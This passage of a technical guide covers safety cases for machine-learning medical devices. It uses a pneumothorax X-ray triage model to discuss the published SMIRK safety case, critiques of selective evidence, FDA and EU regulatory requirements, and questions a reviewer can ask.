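| A radiologist reads every X-ray within four hours | Worklist records, alert after 3.5 hours | Depends on staffing at night |
| The team will notice a fall in sensitivity | Weekly count of misses | Radiologists may miss the same cases |

The most dangerous assumption is that a radiologist reads every X-ray within four hours. If the true sensitivity were 91%, the bottom of the interval, the expected harm would still be below two cases a year. If nobody read the unflagged X-rays, the expected harm would be about 44 cases a year, even at a sensitivity of 94%.

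A much smaller lapse would also exceed the limit. Suppose 5 of the 219 X-rays that the device misses each year never get read, and 1 in 5 of those patients suffers serious harm. That adds one expected case of serious harm to the roughly one already caused by waiting, which brings the total to just over two.

A hospital that cuts its night staff could invalidate the safety case even if the device stays the same. The developer should therefore state the four-hour condition in the instructions for use, and the hospital should name someone to answer the worklist alert.

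### SMIRK, a complete published case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) give a much fuller example from the car industry. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they publish the whole safety case for the learned component of an open-source system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They believe they were the first to apply all of AMLAS independently of its inventors. The learned component is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, and the car exists only in a simulator.

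They also worked with SOTIF, a car-safety standard (ISO 21448) for hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. SOTIF adds to the meanings engineers already give verification and validation. It defines verification as testing known hazardous scenarios and validation as searching for unknown ones. By these definitions, discovering that a model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain was validation, and every later test on untreated patients is verification.

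The team kept SMIRK's operating conditions to a minimum, but the safety case was still large. It needed all 34 AMLAS document types for one component, and the paper has ten authors from six Swedish organisations. A hospital device would also need pat	data, expert labels and studies with clinicians, which are not needed when working in a simulator. Later teams can save some of this effort by reusing the software and the safety case, as the licence allows both.

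Borg and colleagues drew three lessons from the work, and each has a medical counterpart:

- Simulated training data made the negative examples less valid, presumably because a simulated street contains only the objects somebody put there. Artificial X-rays of healthy patients could have the same fault.
- The measures for object detection were unintuitive enough that the team needed internal training. Medical teams face a similar difficulty with sepsis models, whose AUC depends on whether they count patients or individual scores.
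- The formula for choosing the best model contains safety decisions, so the whole team has to agree on it. Choosing a pneumothorax model by its overall sensitivity, for example, would count treated patients as much as untreated ones.

SMIRK shows that outsiders can complete the process. It is weaker evidence that the result is trustworthy, because the team that built the system also decided that the evidence was sufficient. Borg and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider it an open question how to tell when a safety case has adequately addressed a concern.

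### Does a safety case invite selective evidence?

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe, and complained that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work. Her objection fits the case of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

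This could easily happen with a learned model, such as the first pneumothorax device. Its developer could have written a safety case that contained only correct statements, claimed a sensitivity of 94% on the hospital's own X-rays with the test report attached, and never mentioned chest drains.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them, have the people who know the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020 that developers record "defeaters" (specific reasons a claim might be false) and answer each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. The last column of the table above is a simple version of this. AMLAS also requires the team to justify its confidence in the data and the training process at points in the argument.

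Defenders can add that the alternatives are no better protected against omissions. A manufacturer can also leave a bad result out of a checklist, and without a written argument a reviewer may not notice it is missing.

These replies address doubts that somebody has thought of or that a reviewer can infer, but they don't help with a failed test that the developer never mentions. To detect one, the reviewer needs someone outside the team to compare a dated list of planned tests with a log of every test the team ran, and a safety case without those records deserves little trust.

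### What the FDA asks for

The FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014, but its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices has no section for an overall argument. The guidance arranges the evidence by topic, and a manufacturer of the pneumothorax device might respond as follows.

| Section of the draft | Content for the pneumothorax device |
|---|---|
| Device description | Who uses the flag, how it changes the queue, who can alter the threshold |
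| User interface and labelling | What a radiologist sees when an X-ray has no score |
| Risk assessment | The hazard analysis and the measures that reduce each risk |
| Data management | Where the X-rays came from and how the panel labelled them |
| Model description | The type of network and how the team trained it |
| Validation | Sensitivity and specificity, overall and by subgroup |
| Performance monitoring | The weekly count of misses and the alarm limits |
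| Cybersecurity | Protection against altered images or weights |
| Public summary | A short account for hospitals and patients |

According to MedTech Dive, the agency also suggests a model card, a short document with key facts about the model. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) reproduces the table that assigns each item to a part of the application. For instance, the risk assessment goes in the risk management file.

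The guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A year earlier, it was on the second-tier list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations found the draft partly redundant. The separate guidance on change control plans has been final since December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025.

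Even the final version will not bind anyone. In the FDA's usage, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Under the common 510(k) route, the law requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The draft allows the older device to have no AI, as long as the intended use is the same and the new device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Clearance by this route therefore doesn't mean that the FDA has accepted a complete argument like the one in the table of claims.

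The quality-system regulation, by contrast, is law. It now incorporates ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to plan design verification and validation, including methods, acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, statistical techniques with a rationale for the sample size. A manufacturer that can't explain why it tested 300 patients may therefore have a legal problem as well as a scientific one. But the FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with the quality-system rules when it reviews a 510(k), so it may clear a device without checking that explanation.

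### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies check most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, a manufacturer must develop software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation, and supply a clinical evaluation. European guidance from 2020 divides the evidence for that evaluation into three parts: a valid link between the output and the medical condition, technical performance, and clinical performance. The last two roughly match analytical and clinical validation in the V3 framework.

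The AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need a notified body's check. A manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file. However, the Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating and tuning a model during development, so a European file may use the term in a sense that the FDA tells manufacturers to avoid.

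The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that European product law already covers, such as medical devices. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and remove medical devices from the group to which these duties apply directly. Manufacturers planning for 2028 should check whether the proposal has become law. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

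### A draft standard and a catalogue of tools

ISO/IEC 42119-3 covers the verification and validation of AI systems in general, including the conventional software around the model. Its methods include formal proof, simulation and evaluation. The standard was still in draft in 2025, so a manufacturer that cites it should name the version, and a reviewer should check that version's status. Because the standard is general, it can help a team choose methods but can't set an acceptable number of missed collapsed lungs.

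The FDA's Regulatory Science Tools Catalog is the nearest thing to an official toolkit. Scientists at the agency's device laboratories use it to publish test objects, laboratory methods, data sets and software for manufacturers to use where no recognised standard exists. DomID, DRAGen and DxGoals come from the catalog.

The FDA has not evaluated whether the catalogue's tools suit any specific use, so inclusion is not an endorsement. The agency qualifies tools for a stated use through a separate programme, for Medical Device Development Tools, and says the catalogue's tools have not been through it.

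A manufacturer that relies on such a tool therefore has to show that it works for the device in question. The pneumothorax team could deliberately train a model to respond to chest drains, then check whether DomID's clusters separate treated from untreated patients. If they don't, finding no suspicious clusters in the real model is only weak evidence that it ignores drains. The team can also use the FDA's Q-Submission programme to ask for the agency's opinion before applying.

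### Questions for a reviewer

1. **Does the top claim match what the manufacturer tells buyers?** Evidence for sorting a queue doesn't support a brochure that promises to "rule out" a collapsed lung.
2. **When did the team set the limits, and who agreed to them?** The date should be earlier than the first test result, and a clinician's name should be on the document.
3. **Did the team test the version it will sell?** A digital fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if a single weight changes, should be the same in the test report and the product.
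4. **How many tests did the team run?** If the log lists 40 and the application describes 37, the manufacturer should produce the other three.
5. **Which patients are missing from the results?** Suppose the team left 12 untreated collapsed lungs out of the accuracy test because the images were blurred. If the device would have missed all 12, it found 282 of 312, and the interval of 87% to 93% no longer clears the 90% limit.
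6. **What is the worst result in the file, and what did the team do about it?** A file with no bad results suggests that nobody looked hard enough.
7. **Who outside the team tried to break the argument?** The reviewer should see that person's objections as well as the replies.
8. **Which claims depend on the hospital?** Each needs a named person at the hospital who has agreed to keep it true.
9. **If the top claim is false, how many patients will come to harm before anyone finds out, and who can switch the device off?**
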